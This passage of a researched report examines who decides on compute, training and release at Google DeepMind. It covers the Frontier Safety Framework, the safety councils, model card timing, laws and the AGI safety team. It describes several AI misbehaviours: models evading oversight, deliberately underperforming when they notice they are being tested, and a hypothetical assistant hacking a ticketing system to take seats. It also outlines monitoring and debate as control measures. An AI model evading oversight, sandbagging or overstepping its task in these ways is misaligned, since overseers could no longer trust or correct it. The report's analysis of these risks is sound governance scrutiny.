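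Dai's own case is an example. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Gemini couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. Dai thought the models' poor understanding of images was an important gap, concluded that he would never get enough chips at Google to work on it, and left to found a company.

No manager had to forbid the project, and the same thing could happen to a safety project without anyone deciding that safety was unimportant. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and now studies the inner workings of AI models at the startup Goodfire, said that researchers who joined the big training run got chips and promotions, while those who didn't might get no chips.

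The lab also competes with the rest of Google for AI chips. Gardizy and Efrati reported in *Google’s Cloud Unit Gains Key AI Chip Team to Compete With Microsoft* that Google moved the engineers who make those chips into its cloud division in the week of the 2023 merger. The cloud division rents the chips to outside customers and had tense relations with the lab over how many each should get. The cloud division's leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to improve those relations.

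Pichai makes the final decision between them. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said that allocating TPUs had made deciding where to invest more pressing for him than ever, since even Waymo needs them. He reportedly spends an hour every week reviewing how much computing power each project and team uses.

In October, Pichai said that the lab's frontier research and model development get first call on Google's computing power, and that the company then plans for everything else, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, but did not say how much. The cloud division took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 82% more than a year earlier, and had contracts for a further $514 billion of work.

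That priority is Pichai's policy, and he can change it, though the arrangement might please a lab that wanted independence partly to protect its research from commercial pressure. The lab has no legal claim to Google's chips, whereas an outside customer with a signed contract does. Anna Goldie, a former employee, turned down Google's offer of more computing power if she stayed at the lab. She says her startup now has about as much as Google offered, without needing permission from "10 layers above".

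Priority for the lab as a whole also doesn't guarantee resources for any particular team inside it. "Frontier research" could mean studying whether Gemini deceives its users or building a larger Gemini. No public source gives the share of resources that goes to safety work.

Brin has no executive title, but one anonymous source told Cai that he had used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Google declined to comment on his role. The claim rests on that source alone, but Brin's voting power makes it easy to believe. If it is true, a man with no formal job at the lab has been influencing one of its most consequential safety decisions.

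### Before and after

In the table, "No public source" means that no published document or report names who decided. Former employees described Brain's internal market without giving exact dates, so its place in the 2016 and 2022 columns is an inference.

| Decision | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Hassabis at DeepMind; largely individual researchers at Brain | Hassabis at DeepMind; Dean at Google Research, which included Brain | Hassabis, with a Scientific Board led by Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu; Hassabis advises and Brin reportedly has informal influence |
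| The lab's share of Google's computing power | No public source | No public source | Pichai set Google's total supply; no public source on the lab's share | Pichai, who gives frontier research first call |
| Computing power within the lab | An internal market at Brain; probably managers at DeepMind | Probably the same as in 2016 | No public source, though large training runs came first | Probably Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say on major decisions |
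| Approval of products | No public source | No public source | Hassabis ran the Gemini app from October; no public source on final approval | Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini app; no public source on final approval elsewhere in Google |

The row on products has the most gaps. In his April 2024 memo, Pichai wrote that Google was standardising the requirements for launching AI features, but he did not say who could waive them.

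## Who decides whether a model is trained and released?

Google's main public rules for releasing its strongest models are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. The rules cover only severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon. Google's other policies cover biased or unreliable answers. Version 3.1 of the framework came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July. Google used that version's categories in the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October.

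Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains in detail how staff should test a model and respond to the results, but it is much vaguer about who makes the final decision.

### From the first test to approval

The lab starts with scenarios in which a model could contribute to a disaster and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

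| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (tracked) | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (critical) | Help the same attackers enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber (critical) | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
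| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None specified |
| AI research, acceleration (critical) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
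| AI research, automation (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American think tank, and describe how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. The lab added Level 2+, which is meant to stop disloyal employees and well-funded criminal groups.

Before the lab first offers a new frontier model to people outside Google, it normally has to assess how close the model is to each level, mainly through "early warning evaluations". Testers try to give the model extra tools and computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same.

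The lab runs the full assessment only at intervals, so it sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 80 on a hacking test would put a model at the critical level, and that new versions gain up to 10 points between assessments. The alert then has to come at 70 or below. If progress speeds up to 20 points between assessments, an alert at 70 may come too late, and the lab has to lower the threshold to 60 or test twice as often, both of which the framework allows.

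Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is in this buffer zone. According to its model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, it passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as its predecessor had, but did not reach the critical level.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, the lab has to draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but it can include changing the threshold if the lab judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when a test turns out to have been too easy, but it also means that staff with a launch date to meet may change a threshold their model has just crossed.

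When a model reaches a tracked or critical level for misuse, the lab develops safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, checking users' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Staff then try to break those safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a documented argument that this risk is acceptable.

In judging that risk, the lab may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, an attacker gains little from Google's. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but every company can apply it to the others, and then none has to improve its safeguards first.

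The last step before release is approval. A release outside Google happens "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", but Google DeepMind never identifies that function. The governance section added in version 3.1 of the framework mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", but not who makes the final decision. A serious disagreement would presumably end with Kavukcuoglu or, above him, Pichai. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

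The lab may give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the same unnamed function accepts the risk.

### Training and internal use

The framework covers training much less than release. When a model reaches one of its levels for misuse, the lab must show that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, but "this is required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development".

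If a Google model could greatly help someone make a dangerous virus, Google DeepMind could still finish training it and let employees use it without a safety case. The lab reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by staff. That may be right for viruses, since few AI researchers want to make one, and an employee who did would risk getting caught.

The rules are stricter for models that can do AI research or evade oversight. The governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments" of these models, which include using a model to automate AI research or to build Google's internal security systems. A system that improves AI could become dangerous inside the company well before any customer has access. But even for these models, the lab exempts further development from the review.

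During training, the lab does need to protect a model at a critical level adequately against theft before developing it further. The table's recommended security levels would satisfy this requirement, but the lab may also accept a lower level if it matches what other companies do for similar models. The lab may even decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The framework doesn't require anyone's permission to start a large training run. Whoever allocates the chips makes that decision, which means Pichai and probably Kavukcuoglu. A company can roughly predict a model's abilities from smaller models, which weakens the defense that it can't measure them before the model exists. Waiting until the model is finished also carries risks, because thieves can steal it and executives want to sell it.

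### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, was more definite about when to test than later versions. The lab aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Version 2.0, published in February 2025, still referred to detecting dangerous abilities "before and during training". Under version 3.1, staff manage risk "as appropriate, throughout the model development process", and the only assessment with a fixed deadline is the one before a new model's first external release.

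A later version of the same model needs a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the lab believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff do a lighter check after each round of further training to decide this.

The list of dangers has grown more steadily. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a first attempt that the lab aimed to fully implement by early 2025. Version 2.0 added recommended security levels and a more consistent procedure for safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had already used the framework on Gemini 2.0.

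Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new critical level for harmful manipulation. The lab also took an exploratory approach to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In version 3.1, the lab merged that approach with its rules on AI research and made it a regular part of the procedure. It also raised the recommended security for the three kinds of misuse.

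These improvements make the current version more thorough on almost every point except timing and names. Version 2.0 named three internal bodies that could approve a response plan, including two councils at the lab. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

### The two councils

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the older of the two bodies. The lab says the council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams behind them. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, which Shane Legg has led, works alongside it on extreme risks from very powerful systems.

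Google has published the names of these chairs but not a full list of members. The reports on the August 2026 reshuffle did not mention either council, so all three chairs may still be in place. Hassabis's new work on AGI would overlap with that of Legg's council, but none of those reports described him as a member.

Google has described the councils' role in different ways, so it is harder to establish whether they can block a model or only advise. In its technical reports on early Gemini models, the company wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed test results and informed release decisions, which leaves the decisions themselves to someone else. But under version 2.0 of the framework, the councils could "approve" response plans, which implies that they could also refuse them.

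A council can most likely hold up a release in the ordinary course of work, because a product team needs its approval and few managers want to launch over a written objection. But the council gets this power from executives, who can overrule it or change its membership, and no public rule prevents them from doing so. Neither council is known to have stopped a model.

King helped announce versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework and also co-chaired a council that applied it. In a small field, the people who understand the risks best will often both write the rules and judge the cases. One advantage is that Legg and King can see unreleased models and talk to the engineers who built them, which the outsiders at the 2015 ethics board meeting could not usefully do. A disadvantage is that they work for the company that wants to release the models.

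Nobody outside Google's management is known to have a vote on either council. Outsiders had no vote on the executive-staffed review board of 2021 either, though the 3-3-3 plan of 2016 would have given votes to three of them. Outside organisations test some models before release, and Google wrote in a 2025 transparency report to the OECD that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise. These evaluators can change Google's mind if they find a serious problem, but Google decides whether to invite them and what to do about their findings.

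### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, without a model card. It was the company's most capable model at the time, and anyone could try it. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

Fortune (2025) compared the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro with promises Google had made to governments. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include telling the public how outsiders take part in testing. When Fortune asked whether American or British government testers had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer directly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would rush a car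 or a plane to market and check its safety later.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long and left the tests of dangerous abilities to a separate report "coming soon". Readers could learn what the model was for and where it tended to fail, but not how close it came to the critical levels. Google published a fuller report later that spring.

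Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, called the card "meager". A Google spokesperson said that complete safety reports would come "once per model family", according to Fortune. Bankston objected that a company can adapt a model for coding or hacking, and the adapted version may behave very differently from the one in the report. OpenAI disclosed less than Google that month, publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

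In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to define when a model counts as deployed, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and disclose which governments and outside organisations had tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

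Google could reasonably argue that it had kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for publication and let companies withhold commercially sensitive details. But the parliamentarians had the better argument about the commitments' purpose. People had used the model for three weeks before they could read anything official about its safety, and calling it an experiment did not reduce the number of people with access. If Google had tested the model properly beforehand, as it maintained, it could have published the main results on the day of release with little difficulty.

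The dispute was about publication. A company can test a model carefully and still publish its report late, but the report is the only evidence outsiders have that the testing took place.

### Four models in seven weeks

By late 2025 Google was publishing model cards and safety reports faster. Gemini 3 Pro's model card is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model was released, and Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that month. In the summer of 2026, Google published a card for each of three versions of Gemini Flash, a smaller and cheaper model.

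The Gemini 4 family was a harder test because its models came in quick succession. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first on 30 September, and the fourth followed exactly seven weeks later.

| Model | Dates in 2026 | Safety documents on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | Announced 30 September; open to everyone 13 October | Model card, long safety report and a post on safety, all in October |
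| Carbon | Selected cyber defenders from late October; general release 10 November | No card on the lab's list in early November |
| Hydrogen | Available by 18 November | No card on the lab's list in early November |
| Neon | Released 18 November | Later than that list |

Argon had by far the best documentation. Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October. The same day, Anca Dragan, who had co-written the announcement of the first framework, explained the safety work in a separate post (Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

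Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six. It covers each of the framework's levels and has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. One section covers whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which would make every other result less trustworthy.

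The report also covers Google's own use of AI in research. According to its findings, there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but parts of the work are becoming automatic while people stay involved. The first finding matters because, under the framework, a substantial acceleration would put the model at a critical level and bring in the stricter rules for internal use. Only Google has the data to judge whether research has accelerated, because outsiders can't compare how fast its researchers work with how fast they would have worked without the model.

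Carbon came two weeks later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. According to Google's figures in TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), it scored 54.8% with its safeguards off on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. An AI that can find and exploit flaws can help both the people who repair them and criminals.

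Google dealt with this by releasing Carbon in stages. The model went first to a group of cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program, which Google had launched in September for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. Thirteen days after the announcement, it opened Carbon to consumers and businesses (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

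A staged release is a safeguard because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. The framework explicitly treats a small, private release as less risky than a public one. But thirteen days is not long, since the defenders had to find the flaws first and large organisations often take weeks to install a finished repair.

In early November, the lab's list of model cards (Google DeepMind's *Model cards*) had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon, although some defenders had been using Carbon for about a week. This suggests that Google still ties the publication of its documents to general release, which was the practice in dispute with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The circumstances were better this time because Carbon's first users were a selected group. The list predates the releases of 10 and 18 November, so it is not evidence against Google about them.

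Google also split the next release by risk. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a mid-range model for coding and analysis. Paying customers could use it at once, but a version specialised for security went first to Fairwind's members, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

At this pace, it matters especially whether Google counts Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon as new models or as versions of the same model as Argon. Each new model needs its own full assessment, but for versions of one model the lab can rely partly on its work on Argon. The framework's glossary defines two versions as the same model when their abilities come mainly from the same basic training run, and outsiders don't know whether these four share one. Bankston's worry about reports "once per model family" applies directly here, because the family's first and best-documented member was not its strongest.

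Kavukcuoglu would settle a dispute over a model's safety, and he also presents models to customers, as he did in the launch posts for Argon, Carbon and Neon. Chief executives at other AI companies have the same two roles. DeepMind's founders proposed outside trustees to separate them.

### What outside raters measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades the leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts then assigns US-style letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind got a C, up from a C− in July. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and the other companies scored lower than these three.

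The index relies mostly on published documents and on companies' answers to a survey. For tests of dangerous abilities, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records what each company tested for and how much it disclosed about its methods. Reviewers can use this evidence to check whether a company published a threat model or a baseline, but not whether it ran its tests well, so a careful company that publishes little will get a worse grade than it deserves. The December grade also predates version 3.1 of the framework and the long report on Argon, both of which would probably have helped Google.

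Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on transparency using 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, each worth one point. According to the center's *Google Transparency Report*, Google did not get the points for explaining how it pays for licensed data or for naming its main sources of new data written by people. Google said it was withholding those sources for safety and security reasons. The index does not measure whether a model is safe, but a low score means outsiders have less information for judging Google's safety claims.

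Neither rating affects what Google may release. The ratings work by embarrassing companies, and a C does little to embarrass Google because it is close to the best grade in the industry.

### The duties the law now imposes

Since 2025, governments have turned parts of these voluntary promises into law. The most demanding of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its duties apply to a model's "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

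Gemini's provider is almost certainly Google, probably through Google LLC, its main American company. The lab's British company, which has no staff of its own, does not sell Gemini to the public. The framework does not name a legal entity. If this reading is right, the law gives Google's executives another reason to keep the final decision on release, because their company would be liable for the lab's mistakes.

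Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Google has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how to meet these duties. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on the market, so officials may see a report that the public does not.

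Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Alphabet's revenue, almost all of it Google's, passed $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be around $12 billion. The Commission is the first outside body with a formal right to overrule Google on whether a model stays on sale in Europe, but it has no say before the model goes on sale. Its power over models that Google uses only internally is uncertain, since the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

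California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test includes affiliated companies, so Google could not avoid those duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But Google doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for Gemini, so outsiders can't verify which of its models the law covers.

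SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Google skipped a step in its framework for a covered model in California, it would now be breaking the law as well as a promise, which is all it would have broken before 2026. But Google still writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Vague rules are harder to break, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "the appropriate governance function" to a named council.

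The law also requires a transparency report by the day a company deploys a new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. A repeat of the 22-day delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro would very likely be illegal for a covered model, because the law has no general exception for releases that a company calls experimental. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Google makes no commitment in its framework to tell the public about those internal risks.

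Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Google's cloud division alone took in that much about every five minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the fine is hardly a deterrent. A lawsuit by California's attorney general would be more troublesome, because it could bring internal test results into open court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state requires an official to approve a model before a company trains or releases it.

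## What happened to DeepMind's safety research?

Google's release rules depend on people who can assess what a model can do and how it might go wrong. The technical team that studies the most severe risks grew quickly after the 2023 merger, at least until the summer of 2024, and has published a lot. The signs since then are more mixed. In 2026 Google moved a different safety group of about 90 people out of the lab, and two researchers resigned with warnings about the pace of AI development.

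### A few dozen people

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, according to Rohin Shah's *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025). Shah helps lead the team and was recruiting for it, so his more positive claims deserve some skepticism.

In early 2024 DeepMind created a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, who had worked at Waymo and continued to run a safety lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a digest of a TechCrunch report, describes a remit ranging from AGI to chatbots that give bad medical advice.

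Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) explained in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the AGI Safety and Alignment team is the part of DeepMind that works on existential risk. Some members study how to supervise very capable models and what happens inside the models' networks. Others develop and implement the Frontier Safety Framework. A separate team, Gemini Safety, works on Google's current models.

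Shah said in the comments on the LessWrong version of that post that the AGI team had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws its boundaries. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August. This growth of about 90% in twenty months implies a team of roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. No newer headcount appears to be public.

This growth is decent evidence of the safety team's standing in the lab, because such researchers are expensive and the lab could have hired people to improve Gemini instead. But even a team that nearly doubles becomes a smaller part of the lab if the lab grows faster. In early 2025, Shah thought that Anthropic, a far smaller company than Google, probably had a substantially larger safety team. By his rough count, the two had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety over the previous two years.

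Shah also argued that the Frontier Safety Framework showed that Google cared. The team had to win over people across Google, who could have ignored the framework, because approval from Hassabis and Legg was not enough. He conceded that some of these people did not take AGI safety seriously and that more urgent business sometimes took priority. His admission deserves some weight because he was trying to hire people at the time.

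The ethics researchers are harder to trace. DeepMind announced an ethics group in 2017, led by Verity Harding and Sean Legassick (IBTimes UK, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics research group*). Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who had taught political theory at Oxford and done crisis work for the United Nations in Sudan and Lebanon, was encouraged to apply that year. Baird (2026), in *There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?*, profiled Gabriel as the philosopher inside Google DeepMind, so some ethics research evidently survived the merger, but it is unclear how many people do it now.

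### The plan of April 2025

In February 2025 Shah listed what he hoped the team would finish that year, including a public roadmap for AGI safety. The roadmap appeared on 2 April as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security*, a 145-page paper. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarised it for general readers.

The paper concerns harms big enough to damage humanity as a whole. Companies can release most technologies in stages and fix problems as they appear. The researchers reject that approach for harms on this scale, because the first accident could itself cause that much damage. The lab therefore has to prepare before it has clear evidence of the danger, which they call the "evidence dilemma".

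They sort the risks into four areas and concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

| Risk area | How the harm comes about | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person deliberately uses the AI to do harm | Protect the weights, restrict access, train the model to refuse, and monitor use |
| Misalignment | The AI pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Better supervision and training, with monitoring in case they fail |
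| Mistakes ("accidents" in the summary) | The AI causes harm without meaning to | Ordinary engineering practice |
| Structural risks | Many people and systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Mostly outside the paper's scope |

Dragan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with an AI assistant asked to book cinema tickets. It hacks the ticketing system and takes seats that other people have already bought. The user gets the tickets, but in a way they never wanted.

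To prevent this, developers first have to recognise a bad answer, which gets harder as models become more capable. Even Go experts did not see at first how good AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol was. The lab proposes "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In a debate, for example, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Developers then use these judgements to train the model. Because the training may still fail, another AI monitors the model's actions and blocks or flags any it is unsure about.

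A reader on LessWrong doubted that debate would work when the judge lacks the necessary concepts. Suppose an inventor shows your boss a box that he says produces electricity forever. You know that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of conservation of energy and can see the box powering a lamp. Shah replied that the honest debater can break the argument into smaller claims until the boss can check one, and that a dishonest debater will contradict itself under cross-examination. He also wanted to keep the gap in ability between judge and debaters fairly small. That seems sensible, but the lab would also have to maintain this condition as its models improve.

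The plan also assumes that AI won't suddenly become much more capable. If progress is gradual, the team can test its methods on each generation and correct them before the next. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the researchers for stating this assumption openly but did not think it was a safe one. He argued that a model's behaviour can change abruptly once a new strategy starts to work for it, even if its abilities improve smoothly. He also noted that the paper defers the problems of superintelligence and self-improving AI.

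Google still has to make several of the hardest choices. For instance, making an AI agent explain its reasoning in plain language may slow it down. The researchers hope to reduce such drawbacks, but as long as any slowdown remains, somebody at Google has to decide how much speed to give up. The researchers acknowledge that their methods also need good governance.

### Who can stop the work?

Mowshowitz wrote that if an experiment did produce a sudden jump in ability, the existing plan amounted to pressing a big red alarm button. Google would need to settle in advance "who gets to and needs to push that button" and what happens next. There would be little time, and everyone would be under strong pressure not to push it.

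Another LessWrong reader had made a similar complaint about the first Frontier Safety Framework, under which the lab promised only to draw up a response plan if a model crossed a threshold. The reader wanted AI companies to state exactly what would make them stop. Shah and his co-authors agreed that the framework contained no commitments and explained that the science was at an early stage.

That is a fair reason not to fix a threshold, since a badly chosen one could halt a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. But Google can announce who may stop a training run without knowing which test score is dangerous, so the same reason hardly justifies leaving that person unnamed.

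Helen King, the lab's vice-president for responsibility, came closer to a commitment in July 2026. King told Axios that if a model were reaching a critical level without adequate safeguards, "then we would not be launching" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). King added that no model had got that far. Like the framework, the promise covers launches but not further training. It also leaves open who would decide if King thought the safeguards inadequate and the people running Gemini disagreed. The AGI Safety Council only makes recommendations, so Kavukcuoglu would have the last word.

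### Limits on publishing

In the same week as the AGI safety paper, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer papers now.

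Google DeepMind answered that it was committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies would still let its teams publish.

The dispute over most of this research is commercial. Google published the transformer and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, so a six-month publication delay is understandable. Some people who worry about AI safety would even welcome the delay, because it might slow the spread of methods for building stronger models.

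Other labs may need DeepMind's safety findings, and the public has an interest in hearing bad news about Gemini. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared looking hostile to OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

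The AGI safety team could still publish. It released the 145-page paper, and about ten of its members had spent the previous year supervising some 50 outside researchers, who produced around 25 papers. But these publications don't show what the lab held back, and it is unclear whether a safety paper that revealed something useful about training Gemini would count as "strategic".

### The responsibility team leaves the lab

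In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo, drawing on an internal email, reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) relays her report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

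Besides writing policy papers, the team tests whether Google's models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Members told managers that the move would make them less independent and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups instead. Google rejected the criticism, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

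Leaving the lab does not necessarily weaken the testers, because they no longer share managers with the developers. But global affairs staff have their own reason to want good test results, because they have to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe. The testers also lose the daily contact with developers that Pichai considered important in April 2024, when he moved other responsible AI teams into the lab. It is not known how much those teams overlap with the testers.

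Google had tried something similar with RESIN, a group that reviewed the company's AI projects for ethical problems. RESIN had stopped the release of image generators and of voice software that people could have used for deepfakes. In 2022 Google put the group under global affairs, promising "more centralized governance", while some members worried about the effect on their work. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes the group's breakup. RESIN's advice was optional for most teams, whereas the tests for weapons risks are part of a written procedure.

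Those tests have continued. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published about six weeks after the move, covered chemical and biological weapons in detail. Much of that work probably began before the reorganisation, so reports on models that Google develops in 2027 will be better evidence of its effect.

### Who left over safety

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned in September 2026. According to *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All* (Kanchwala, 2026), Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Engels had worked on the AGI safety team, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported.

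Their public warnings were mostly about the technology and its pace, which are concerns at Google's competitors too, so they are weak evidence that Google was depriving safety research of resources. They do show that people close to the work did not think safety research was keeping up with the technology. The departures also left the team with fewer people, and Shah had called people its biggest bottleneck by far.

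Other people left for different reasons. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left over Google's Pentagon deal. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at Character.ai, a chatbot startup, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer's later move to OpenAI was part of the competition for star researchers, and nobody has presented it as a protest about safety. The burnout and missed deadlines that Nolan described that summer are also a separate problem.

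### The missing number

The best single measure of safety's standing at DeepMind would be its share of the lab's computing power. Google does not publish that share, the safety teams' budget, or how often those teams' objections have delayed a model.

Shah wrote in early 2025 that none of the AGI safety team's projects was short of computing power and that he did not expect this to change. He guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. His first-hand account is evidence against the idea that Google was denying the team chips. But researchers tend to choose projects that fit the computing power they have, so a team could truthfully report no shortage whether it had 1% or 10% of the lab's chips. Shah was also writing before the shortages of 2026.

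Although he was one of the team's leaders, he was "pretty unsure" whether Google had spent more on its technical AGI safety team than Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, had spent on the same field. He was counting only the running costs of teams like his, and left out Google's other safety work.

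## What happened to the ban on weapons and surveillance?

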